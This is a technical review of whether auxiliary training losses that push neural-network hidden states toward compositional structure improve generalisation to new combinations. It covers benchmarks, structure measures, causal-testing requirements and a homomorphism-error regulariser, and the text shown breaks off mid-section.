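# Training losses that push hidden states toward compositional structure, and whether they improve generalisation

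## Compositional generalisation and auxiliary losses: the background

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a neural network learns to turn short commands into sequences of actions from examples that include "jump", "walk twice" and "look then walk", and is then tested on "jump twice". A person who understood the training examples can work out the answer, JUMP JUMP, because "jump" names an action and "twice" repeats whatever comes before it. Networks often fail on commands like this, and some get nearly all of them wrong despite translating their training commands almost perfectly.

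One proposed remedy is to train the network with a second loss term (an auxiliary loss, or regulariser) that penalises internal representations which do not break down into reusable parts. Researchers hope that a network which builds its representation of "walk twice" from "walk" and "twice" will build "jump twice" in the same way. This works only if the penalty changes the internal structure and that structure affects the network's answers, and either condition can hold without the other.

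### Training, testing and hidden states

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training measures the mismatch between the network's output for an example and the correct output as a single number, the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of examples. The usual loss for language is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct word or action. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

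An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) describe each example by its primitives (the smallest parts, such as "jump") and the rule that combines them. They call an OOD test compositional if every primitive and every rule in it occurs somewhere in training, but no pairing of primitives and rule does. For example, "jump twice" can be in the test if training includes "jump" and "walk twice" but not "jump twice".

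The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same networks. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained 180 variants of recurrent network on commands like those above. When they split the commands at random, the best variant translated 99.8% of the unseen ones correctly. When training included "jump" only on its own, along with every composed command for the other verbs, the best variant got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right. But the same restriction on "turn left" did little harm, with a best score of 90.3%. They suggest this is because the action LTURN still appeared in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had direct evidence of how it behaves in context. If so, a high score on a split like this is weaker evidence of compositional generalisation.

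A network computes intermediate vectors, called hidden states, between its input and output. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below and produces new ones. Recurrent networks, the best known of which is the LSTM (long short-term memory), read one word at a time and update a running vector. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a separate vector for every position in the text. Attention heads move information between these positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can read from and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. At the word "twice", for example, a head might put most of its weight on "jump". Each layer has several heads running in parallel. The transformers in this literature can be tiny. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An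 and Du (2026) train transformers with hidden states of 128 numbers and four heads per layer. A regulariser can act on the hidden states of chosen layers or on the attention weights of chosen heads.

Lake and Baroni also compared the hidden states of a network that had failed on "jump", using the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Similarly, "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), but the nearest neighbour of "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. The network had therefore not learned to represent "jump" like the other verbs. Such results are a reason to try regularisers, but they don't show whether moving "jump" closer to "walk" would have repaired the failure.

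### What makes a representation compositional

Write Φ(a) for the hidden state that a network computes for an expression a, and a∘b for the expression that combines a with b. The representation is compositional if some fixed rule ⋆ gives the vector for the whole from the vectors for the parts:

Φ(a∘b) ≈ Φ(a) ⋆ Φ(b)

Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. An and Du call the amount by which a network departs from the property its homomorphism error.

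Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the first identifying the action and the second counting repetitions, so that Φ(walk) = (1, 1), Φ(look) = (2, 1) and Φ(jump) = (3, 1). Let Φ(twice) = (0, 1), and let ⋆ be ordinary addition. Then "walk twice" gets (1, 2), and the same rule gives (3, 2) for "jump twice", a command that never occurred in training. If the network computes (0.4, 1.2) for "jump twice" instead, the squared distance from the rule's answer is 2.6² + 0.8² = 7.4, which a regulariser can use as a penalty.

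Addition does not work for every construction because it ignores order. "Look then walk" and "walk then look" would both get (3, 2), which is also the vector for "jump twice". A different rule for "then" avoids this collision. If ⋆ adds ten times the second vector to the first, "look then walk" becomes (12, 11) and "walk then look" becomes (21, 11). Researchers seldom write such rules by hand. An and Du, for instance, train small auxiliary functions to find them.

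A sufficiently flexible ⋆ could memorise a separate answer for every pair of parts, and then almost any set of hidden states would satisfy the formula. The formula also holds perfectly, with addition as ⋆, for a network that maps every expression to (0, 0) and so retains no information. A low error is therefore evidence of compositional structure only if the hidden states still distinguish one command from another and ⋆ is either reasonably simple or also works on pairs it was not fitted to.

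The rule above is the algebraic form of compositional structure, but other regularisers aim at tree-shaped structure, the grouping of words into phrases. In "The author next to the senators is good", the verb agrees with "author", although "senators" is nearer, because "next to the senators" is a phrase inside the subject. A parse tree records this nesting, and a tree-shaped regulariser rewards hidden states or attention patterns that match it. The algebraic rule also depends on grouping. "Walk and jump twice" means WALK JUMP JUMP if "twice" combines with "jump" first, and WALK JUMP WALK JUMP if it combines with the whole of "walk and jump".

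For image models, the target is usually a factored (or disentangled) representation, in which each attribute has its own part of the vector. For example, if four slots stand for red, blue, circle and square, then a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0), a blue circle is (0, 1, 1, 0) and a blue square is (0, 1, 0, 1). The dot product of two of these vectors is the number of attributes the objects share, which is one for the two circles and zero for the red circle and the blue square. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) call a representation compositionally structured when the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Factored vectors also satisfy the algebraic rule, with addition as ⋆, since the red circle is the sum of a "red" vector and a "circle" vector, but they don't represent order or nesting. Lippl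 and Stachenfeld also prove that compositionally structured representations do not by themselves guarantee correct answers on new combinations.

### The objective and its weight

Regularisers of all these kinds enter training through the same formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × structure penalty

The task loss is the loss the network would be trained on without the structure penalty, typically cross-entropy. The structure penalty, 7.4 in the example, grows as the hidden states depart from the desired form. The regulariser weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss.

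Suppose the task loss stands at 0.5 and the penalty at 7.4. With λ = 0.001 the penalty adds 0.0074 to the total, the training algorithm has almost no reason to act on it, and the hidden states end up roughly where they would have been without it. If generalisation does not improve in such a run, that says nothing about the value of the structure, because the structure never changed. With λ = 10 the penalty adds 74 and swamps the task. The network can then lower its total loss fastest by satisfying the penalty at any cost, for example by squeezing all its hidden states towards a single point, and accuracy falls even on familiar commands. (Strictly, what counts is how steeply each term changes with the weights, more than how large it is, but the picture is the same.)

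There may be a range of λ between these extremes in which the structure changes and the network still learns its task, but generalisation won't necessarily improve within it. A good value for one network also doesn't carry over to another, because under the additive rule above, doubling every hidden state quadruples the penalty without changing the structure. A result at a single value of λ is therefore weak evidence, especially if the result is negative.

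A penalty of this sort is a soft constraint. The network can violate it wherever doing so reduces the task loss by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty is used only during training, so it does not change the network's size or design. The main alternatives are to build the structure into the network or to supply more data.

Building compositional structure into a network guarantees that the structure is there. In an early proposal from the 1980s, Paul Smolensky used tensor products to multiply a vector for a filler (say, Ann) by a vector for its role (say, the person who makes an introduction), so that the representation of a sentence contains its constituents by construction. Lake and Baroni suggested giving a network a separate learned function for each modifier, so that it would only have to apply the functions in the right order.

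Another approach is to add training data without changing the network or the loss. Lake and Baroni also tried this, adding a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. Their best network scored 38.3% on the remaining "jump" commands with 8 added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. Later methods come close to perfect scores on the standard tests. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), they either need augmented data, which probably means bigger models and longer training, or rely on drastic redesigns that nobody has shown to work beyond those tests.

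A regulariser seems to take less work than either alternative, but someone must know what the parts are and supply word pairs, parse trees or attribute labels during training. The regularised network therefore receives information that the plain one does not, and a fair comparison has to allow for this.

### The benchmarks

SCAN is Lake and Baroni's set of 20,910 navigation commands, built from 13 words and each paired with a sequence of actions drawn from six possible ones. Besides the "jump" test, it has a length test, in which models train on commands that need up to 22 actions and are tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best of Lake and Baroni's original networks scored 20.8% on the length test.

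Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) requires a model to translate English sentences into logical representations of their meaning. Some test items put a familiar word into a familiar structure in which that word did not appear during training. Others combine familiar structures in new ways. For example, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" appears only as a grammatical object in training but as a subject in the test. The networks Kim and Linzen tested were much less accurate on new combinations of structures than on new placements of words.

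*BLiMP* (2019), by Warstadt and colleagues, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A language model gets a pair right when it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. SyntaxGym hosts 34 suites of grammatical tests that Hu and colleagues used in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). These tests compare probabilities only at the words relevant to each test. For example, a model should give "sleeps" a higher probability than "sleep" after "The cat".

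SCAN and COGS fix both the training set and the test set, so the experimenter knows which combinations are new. BLiMP and SyntaxGym fix only the test set, and measure whether a language model has learned English grammar from whatever text it was trained on. Some of their sentence patterns may be common in that text. A regulariser that raises a BLiMP score has improved the model's grammar, which is related to compositional generalisation but not the same.

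All four have known weaknesses. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced much of the difficulty of COGS to three incidental details of the notation models must use for their answers. In SCAN and COGS, the input also states what to combine and in what order. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, built a puzzle in which a model must itself find a sequence of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. Their largest transformer solved 79.6% of an ordinary held-out test, 55.3% of a test built around interacting moves, and 15.8% of the hardest part of that second test. When the input spelled out all but the last move, as it does in SCAN, the gap mostly closed.

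The grammar tests also have problems. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, checked the human judgments for 348 BLiMP pairs and found 19 in which at most half of the judges preferred the sentence labelled correct. SyntaxGym has only about 20 to 40 items per pattern, as *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) points out, so small improvements on it are hard to distinguish from noise.

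### The debate behind the tests, and where models stand

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain the systematicity of human thought. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands it also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbolic system represents the first sentence as a relation with three terms, I(a, b, c), arranged in a tree, and a system that can do this can by default also represent I(b, c, a). A neural network need not work this way. It might store each sentence whole, as in a list, and even if the list were complete, that would not explain why it was complete. Smolensky, one of the chief opponents, accepted this part of the argument and offered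 his tensor products as an answer to it. The original claim concerned representations more than behaviour, and *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) examines this distinction. Thirty years after the original argument, Lake and Baroni turned it into a behavioural test for the networks of their day, and its most quoted result is the 1.2% accuracy on "jump".

Researchers are still divided over how compositional neural networks are. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, hold that a gap in compositionality between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before", and they add that people are not perfectly systematic either. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They re-examined a network that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 on a large family of artificial languages to make it systematic,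 and found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training data. Much of the disagreement is about which standard to apply. Griffiths and colleagues compare networks with what people actually do, while Goodale and Mascarenhas want an explanation of why systematic behaviour should occur.

Fu and Liu fine-tuned two language models, Qwen-2.5 (seven billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (eight billion), on the training sets of the standard benchmarks. Both models scored above 80% on COGS, but only 18.4% and 11.9% on SCAN's length test, no better than the best small recurrent network of 2017. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole answers instead of single words, raised both SCAN scores to about 23%.

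Prompting alone gives much lower scores on COGS. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave large models a handful of worked examples and no further training, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 36.0% of their COGS items. They also used SCAN, but warn that it may have been in the models' training data.

Those models are from 2024, and the systems of late 2026 are far stronger. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe current models as able to solve superhuman tasks but still unreliable at composing familiar skills. In their experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model improved on the short tasks it trained on, but its results on versions 2 to 64 times longer lagged behind. The same model did much better on the long versions inside a program that cut the input into short pieces and called the model on each, so that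 the composition happened in the program rather than in the hidden states.

The largest models have little room left to improve on grammar tests such as BLiMP. Tang and Qu asked three commercial models to pick the better sentence in pairs from BLiMP, and the models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did.

None of this settles what a regulariser does, because its effect is hard to test in a large pretrained model. We can't list the combinations in such a model's training text, so we can't tell which test items are new to it. An and Du give this as their reason for training small transformers from scratch on an artificial language.

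## From a measure that predicts generalisation to a test of cause

The simplest way to find out whether compositional structure matters is to measure it in many trained networks and check whether those with more of it handle new combinations better. These studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. Even a strong correlation does not show that training a network towards the measure would help. Showing that takes an experiment with several controls.

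### Structure in the codes that networks invent

Much of the early evidence comes from communication games. A speaker network sees an object, such as a red circle, and sends a short string of symbols to a listener network, which must identify the object. The networks have to develop their own language during training. The message is analogous to a hidden state but is easier to inspect because it consists of discrete symbols.

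*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) introduced tree reconstruction error (TRE). The researcher chooses a rule ⋆ for combining parts and a way to measure distance, then searches for a vector for each primitive so that the combined vectors match the network's representations as closely as possible. TRE is the average distance that remains, so a lower value means more compositional structure.

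Suppose a network represents each object by a single number and ⋆ is addition. If a red circle gets 3, a red square 5, a blue circle 4 and a blue square 6, TRE is zero, because the values red = 1, blue = 2, circle = 2 and square = 4 reproduce all four numbers. If the blue square gets 10 instead, no choice of values brings the average error below 1.

Andreas trained 100 speaker–listener teams to communicate about pairs of objects and held out a third of the possible pairs for testing. Teams with lower TRE had a smaller gap between their scores on familiar and new pairs (r = 0.50), but they also had lower scores overall (r = 0.57). This was largely due to speakers with trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever they saw. Such a code is easy to reconstruct from parts, and it shows no gap because the team does equally badly on familiar and new pairs. Both correlations persisted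 among teams that scored above 0.5 on new pairs (r = 0.6 and 0.38), so trivial codes don't explain them completely.

An older and more common measure is topographic similarity. For every pair of inputs, the researcher counts the attributes in which they differ and the edits needed to turn one input's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these two counts. It is high for a code in which a red circle is "ab", a red square "ac" and a blue square "dc", because changing one attribute changes one letter.

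Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, compared topographic similarity with two measures of their own. One of them, positional disentanglement, is high when each position in the message carries information about a single attribute. For a symbol s in a given position, it equals

(I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)) / H(s)

averaged over positions. Here I(s; a₁) is the information that the symbol gives about the attribute it reveals most about, I(s; a₂) is the same for the runner-up, and H(s) is the symbol's entropy, or overall variability. Their other measure applies the same calculation to symbol counts and ignores order.

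They tried 141 combinations of input size, message length and alphabet, and tested each team on attribute combinations missing from its training. Any of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy in only 4 of the 141 settings, which is about what chance would produce from so many tests at their threshold of p < 0.01. But they usually ran ten teams per setting, and with ten teams a correlation must be about 0.8 or higher to reach that threshold, so the count by itself is weak evidence that there is no relationship. There is better evidence from a setting with many successful runs, where codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

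So a code could generalise without much structure of these kinds. Codes with high positional disentanglement usually did generalise, though. Of those that scored above 0.5 on it, 90% had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% for topographic similarity. In games about photographs, *Emergent Communication* (2022) also found that gains in generalisation did not come with gains in topographic similarity.

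Conklin and Smith, whose study forms a chapter of *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), object that these measures capture regularity, not compositionality. Synonyms and free word order lower topographic similarity, even though "Ann gave Bill a book" and "Ann gave a book to Bill" are equally compositional. In their games, larger networks developed less regular codes (average topographic similarity fell from 0.21 to 0.14) but generalised no worse. Regularity predicted accuracy on new combinations early in training, but the link faded once the codes were regular enough for the task.

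The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) concludes from this work that Chaabouni and colleagues missed the correlation between compositionality and generalisation because of a flaw in topographic similarity. This seems too strong, because Conklin and Smith treat successful generalisation as the sign that a code is compositional, which makes the link true by definition. Their definition also gives a regulariser no target separate from generalisation itself.

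### Structure in hidden states

In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) measured how closely a transformer's computation resembles a tree. A strictly tree-shaped computation builds the vector for "red apples" from "red" and "apples" alone. So they computed the vector for each phrase twice, once normally and once with attention to words outside the phrase blocked, and took the distance between the two results. They then searched the possible bracketings of the sentence for the tree whose phrases had the smallest total distance, and called this tree the tree projection.

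The tree score is the average total distance over random trees minus the total for the tree projection. Without this subtraction, a network that ignored context altogether would look perfectly tree-like, because its distance would be zero for every tree.

Murty and colleagues trained a four-layer encoder with five random seeds on COGS and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. They saved the network at regular intervals and computed its tree score and accuracies each time. On both datasets, accuracy on new combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score than with ordinary validation accuracy. They suggest choosing the most tree-like network among saved versions with similar validation accuracy. But the roughly 500 saved versions per dataset come from only five training runs, and on COGS the tree score and accuracy both rise during training.

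*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) also finds a correlation, in pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured the share of the variation in each encoder's vectors that can be explained by a sum of one vector per attribute. This share was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained encoders and between 0.12 and 0.42 for random baselines. They then trained linear classifiers on 10% of the attribute combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Encoders with a higher share had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and a randomly initialised encoder ranked near the bottom on both measures. Some of this correlation may come from the test itself, since a linear classifier transfers best when each attribute contributes its own fixed vector.

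The evidence from language models is weaker. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models two-step tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the book's title, and looked for the intermediate answer (the author) in the hidden states. In a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the strength of this signal accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. For films, the model could give the director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director in its hidden states.

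Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested whether models correctly infer, for example, that a red car is a car but an alleged thief may not be a thief. On one such test, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model scored 78 out of 100 before instruction tuning and 18 after it. Yet across models, simple classifiers trained on the hidden states still recovered the relevant distinctions better than chance. Dhar and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the models use that information to answer.

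Among measures built on the algebraic rule, An and Du's homomorphism error has the strongest result. It accounted for 73% of the variation in OOD accuracy (R² = 0.73) in experiments where they injected varying amounts of noise.

### Why prediction does not license intervention

This example uses five small networks, and all its numbers are invented. "Narrow" training data pairs each verb with only a few modifiers, and "varied" data pairs each verb with many.

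| Network | Training data | Regulariser | Structure error | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | narrow | no | 0.7 | 41% |
| B | narrow | no | 0.5 | 39% |
| C | varied | no | 0.3 | 81% |
| D | varied | no | 0.1 | 79% |
| E | narrow | yes | 0.1 | 40% |

Across the four unregularised networks, structure error accounts for 76% of the variation in accuracy. A straight line fitted to them predicts 83% accuracy for a network with an error of 0.1. Network E reaches that error through a regulariser, but its accuracy is 40%. The prediction fails because varied data had produced both the low error and the high accuracy in networks C and D. The correlation would still be useful for choosing among unregularised networks, but it did not correctly predict the effect of the regulariser.

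Varied data is a plausible common cause of compositional structure and better generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues found that the number of possible inputs predicted accuracy on new combinations (ρ = 0.86) far better than any of their structural measures, and the effect remained when they held the number of distinct training examples constant. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that more diverse training combinations improve generalisation in image models, and that the models which generalise well have the linear structure described above. In An and Du's experiments, the noise may have damaged the structure and the accuracy separately. Training time could be the common cause in the results of Murty and colleagues.

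Generalisation may also cause the compositional structure, rather than the reverse. Suppose a network learns a general procedure for "twice" that copies whatever action comes before it. Every verb then goes through the same procedure, which gives the hidden states for "walk twice", "look twice" and "jump twice" a regular arrangement. A regulariser that forces the same arrangement on a network without the procedure may not teach it the procedure. The main theorem of Uselis and colleagues likewise derives linear structure from generalisation, given some conditions on training. They also prove a converse, but it requires the structure to hold for every combination, and a regulariser can act only on the combinations in the training set.

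Ordinary training may also produce the structure as a by-product that no later layer uses. The results of Dhar and colleagues are consistent with this, since the information stayed in the hidden states while the answers got much worse. If so, making the structure tidier would change the measure without improving generalisation.

Finally, a network can satisfy a measure without having compositional structure, as when all its hidden states collapse to a single point. This matters much more for a training target than for a diagnostic. Andreas found trivial codes with low TRE even though nothing in training rewarded a low value. With TRE in the loss, training would push the network toward such codes. Similarly, a regulariser based on the raw distances of Murty and colleagues could push a network to ignore context, which would make it fail on any sentence where context matters.

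### Changing the structure directly

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, avoided the problem of common causes by designing the codes by hand. Each input had two attributes, each with 31 possible values. In the compositional code, the first symbol gave the first attribute and the second symbol gave the second. In the entangled code, the symbols gave the difference and the sum of the attributes (wrapping round at 31), so the input (5, 3) became (2, 8) and a listener needed both symbols to recover either attribute. They trained new listeners on each code, with 20 random seeds per condition.

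When the task was to recover the two attributes, listeners got 97% of new combinations right with the compositional code and at most 10% with the entangled one. When the task was to output the attributes' difference and sum, they got 97% right with the entangled code and 6% with the compositional one. On a third task, which required other arithmetic on the attributes, they got 0% with both codes. Structure can have a very large causal effect on generalisation, but only if it matches what the task requires. A regulariser built around the wrong parts could make generalisation worse.

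A researcher can't set the hidden states of a learning network by hand in this way, because they change with every training step. A common alternative is ablation, which means switching off a unit in a trained network and measuring how much performance drops. This shows whether the trained network relies on the unit, but not whether it had to learn to. The other units developed alongside the removed one, so performance may collapse even if a network trained without that unit would have done just as well. Ablation can also make essential information look unimportant, because removing one unit does little if others carry the same information.

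### The class selectivity experiment

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, dealt with these problems by changing the loss. Their experiment is old and concerns image classification rather than compositionality, but it is still a good model of how to test whether an internal property of a network causes its performance.

The property was class selectivity, the tendency of a single unit to respond much more to one class of image than to others. Selective units are common in trained networks, and researchers often use them to explain how a network works. Some earlier studies had found that networks with more selective units generalised worse, but some ablation experiments had suggested that selectivity was useful.

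For each unit, Leavitt and Morcos computed the average activation for every class and then a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the average activation for the unit's favourite class and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A unit with an average of 0.9 for its favourite class and 0.3 for the rest has an index of 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They averaged it over the units in each layer and then over layers, and added the result to the training loss:

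loss = cross-entropy − α × average SI

Because training minimises the loss, a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. At α = 0 the network trains normally. Changing α can therefore raise or lower selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each value of α.

On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the unregularised networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%, with 95% confidence intervals of less than 0.2 percentage points either side. The gain shrank with stronger penalties. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back at its starting level, and beyond −3.5 accuracy fell steadily. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy significantly even at the smallest positive α tested, and accuracy was down to about 25% at α =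 5.

The gain did not appear on CIFAR10, an easier set of images. Selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, but no reduction improved it. Raising selectivity was harmful there too. In both cases, the networks needed much less selectivity than they naturally learned.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the regulariser had only rotated the representation. The index treats each unit separately, so a network could lower the penalty through rotation alone. Each unit would then respond to a mixture of classes, but a weighted sum of units would be as selective as before, and the next layer could use it just as easily. They compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, whose results don't change under rotation. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, penalised networks would have been about as close to unpenalised ones as to each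 other. On Tiny ImageNet, they were further from the unpenalised networks than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest, α = −0.1.

They also searched for the weighted sum of units that was most selective. Its selectivity fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty had therefore removed selectivity from most of the network rather than shifting it from single units to combinations of them.

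They checked whether accuracy fell at positive α because units had raised their index by staying silent for nearly all images. At α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped, most units were still active for at least 80% of images.

### The tests a causal claim must pass

The class selectivity experiment and the ways a correlation can mislead suggest six requirements for any claim that a regulariser improves generalisation through compositional structure.

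- A manipulation check must show that the structure changed. The value of the penalty itself is not enough, because the network may have found a cheap way to lower it. A separate measure is better, as is a check on inputs outside the training set.

- A sham regulariser must do worse. This is a loss of the same form with a random or wrong target, such as random parse trees in place of correct ones. Almost any extra loss term changes training somewhat, for example by keeping the hidden states small, and the sham shows how much of the gain comes from that. The plain network has to be in the comparison as well, since the real regulariser could beat the sham only because the sham does damage. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) applies the same idea to a measure: it divides TRE for real attributes by TRE for randomly assigned ones.

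- Pushing the structure the other way should have the opposite effect, or at least a different one. If rewarding and penalising a property both help by the same amount, the property is probably not the reason. A later experiment on attention in the language model BERT uses both signs too. This test works best with a bounded measure like the selectivity index. A squared distance has no upper limit, so a network rewarded for increasing it may simply produce enormous hidden states and fail for that reason.

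- The experimenter must try several values of λ. Had Leavitt and Morcos tested only α = −3 on Tiny ImageNet, they would have concluded that selectivity made no difference, and at a much stronger penalty they would have concluded that networks need it. The whole curve also shows whether accuracy changes when the structure does.

- The baseline must get equal tuning. Suppose accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of three points and the regulariser does nothing. The best of ten single runs at different values of λ will still beat the average run by about 4.6 points. The plain network should therefore get as many attempts, over settings such as its learning rate and training time, and the experimenter should choose all settings on data other than the final test.

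- There must be enough random seeds, and OOD tests need more of them than ordinary tests do. With 20 runs of their smallest network, Conklin and Smith had a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points on familiar kinds of input and ±7.1 points on new combinations. With five runs, the second interval would be more than twice as wide. A gain of two points, like the one on Tiny ImageNet, would be invisible.

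Leavitt and Morcos meet most of these requirements. Their use of both positive and negative α partly serves as a sham control, because merely adding a term to the loss would not be expected to help with one sign and hurt with the other. But penalising selectivity could still help in some general way, such as by making units share information more evenly. One way to test that would be to penalise selectivity for random groups of images unrelated to the classes.

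### Total and mediated effects

A regulariser can affect accuracy by two routes:

added loss → intended structure → accuracy on new combinations

added loss → anything else it changes → accuracy on new combinations

The total effect is the sum of both. It is fairly easy to measure, because the experimenter decides which networks get the extra loss and can compare their average accuracy with that of the plain networks. This comparison is enough for someone who just wants a better network. The mediated effect is the part that occurs because the loss produces the intended structure, and only this part supports the idea that compositional representations cause compositional generalisation.

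Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plain networks score 40% on new combinations, networks with a sham regulariser 46%, and networks with the real one 55%. The real regulariser adds 15 points. The sham adds 6, so the other 9 depend on the target being correct. But the structure of the hidden states may not mediate all 9, because correct parse trees contain information about grammar, and a network might learn from that information without its hidden states taking the intended tree-like form.

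Even if the regularised networks with the most structure are also the most accurate, this doesn't show that structure causes the gain, because the experimenter assigned only the loss, not the amount of structure that each network ended up with. Favourable starting weights might increase both structure and accuracy, which brings back the problem of common causes. A better test is to disturb the structure in a finished regularised network, while changing as little else as possible, and see whether the gain disappears. Ablation is suitable here because the question is now what the trained network uses, not what it needed in order to learn.

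The distinction also matters when a regulariser appears to do nothing. If better structure raises the score by five points and the constraint lowers it by five by making the task harder to learn, the total effect is zero even though the structure helps. A manipulation check and a range of values of λ can make this explanation more or less plausible, but a single null result is consistent with both this explanation and the structure having no effect.

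## Homomorphism error: a regulariser tested on small transformers

An and Du test whether homomorphism error predicts generalisation and whether using it as a regulariser improves generalisation. Their earlier workshop paper, *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (2026), reports a strong correlation between the error and OOD accuracy, but no training on the measure. In the longer paper, they add the regulariser and conclude that enforcing a low error "causally" improves generalisation. The regularised networks did score higher, but almost any set of hidden states can satisfy the penalty as the paper defines it, so it is hard to attribute the gain to compositional structure.

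### Two kinds of error

Homomorphism is a concept from algebra that Richard Montague applied to meaning in language. As *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) explains, each rule in Montague's theory pairs a way of joining expressions with a way of computing the meaning of the result from the meanings of the parts. If the two always agree, the map from expressions to meanings is a homomorphism, and a finite set of rules covers expressions of any depth. An and Du replace meanings with hidden states and measure how far a network is from being a homomorphism.

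Their commands resemble SCAN's. They contain verbs such as "walk", "jump", "look" and "turn", modifiers such as "twice" and "thrice", and connectors such as "then". The correct output for "jump twice then look" is "jump jump look". There is one error for modifiers and one for sequences:

modifier error = average of d(Φ(m(e)), ⋆ₘ(Φ(e)))

sequence error = average of d(Φ(e₁ c e₂), ⋆_c(Φ(e₁), Φ(e₂)))

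In the first formula, e might be "jump" and m(e) "jump twice". Each modifier has its own operator ⋆ₘ, a learned function that here predicts the vector for "jump twice" from the vector for "jump". In the second formula, c is a connector such as "then", and ⋆_c predicts the vector for "jump then look" from the vectors for "jump" and "look". The distance d is the mean squared error, the squared difference averaged over the 128 numbers in a hidden state.

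To measure the error in a trained network, An and Du collect examples of each kind of phrase from the training commands and fit the operators to them. The measure is the error that remains after fitting. They fit three families of operator (linear maps, bilinear maps and small neural networks) separately at each layer, and report the average error of the three. Averaging keeps the result from depending on one choice of operator, but a network whose structure one family captures perfectly can still have a positive error because another family fits it badly.

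A transformer has a vector for "jump" and another for "twice", but no single vector for the phrase. An and Du therefore define the phrase's vector as the average of the two:

Φ(jump twice) = ½(h_jump + h_twice)

For sequences they likewise average the vectors of the two parts. Most of the problems with the regulariser come from this definition.

### Training on the error

The regulariser covers only the modifier error, which had reacted more strongly to noisy training data than the sequence error. An and Du apply it at layers 2 and 4 of a four-layer transformer:

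total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (modifier error at layer 2 + modifier error at layer 4) / 2

The operators in this loss are neural networks with two layers. Unlike the modifier operators in the definition above, each takes two vectors as its input, one for the verb and one for the modifier. Training proceeds as follows:

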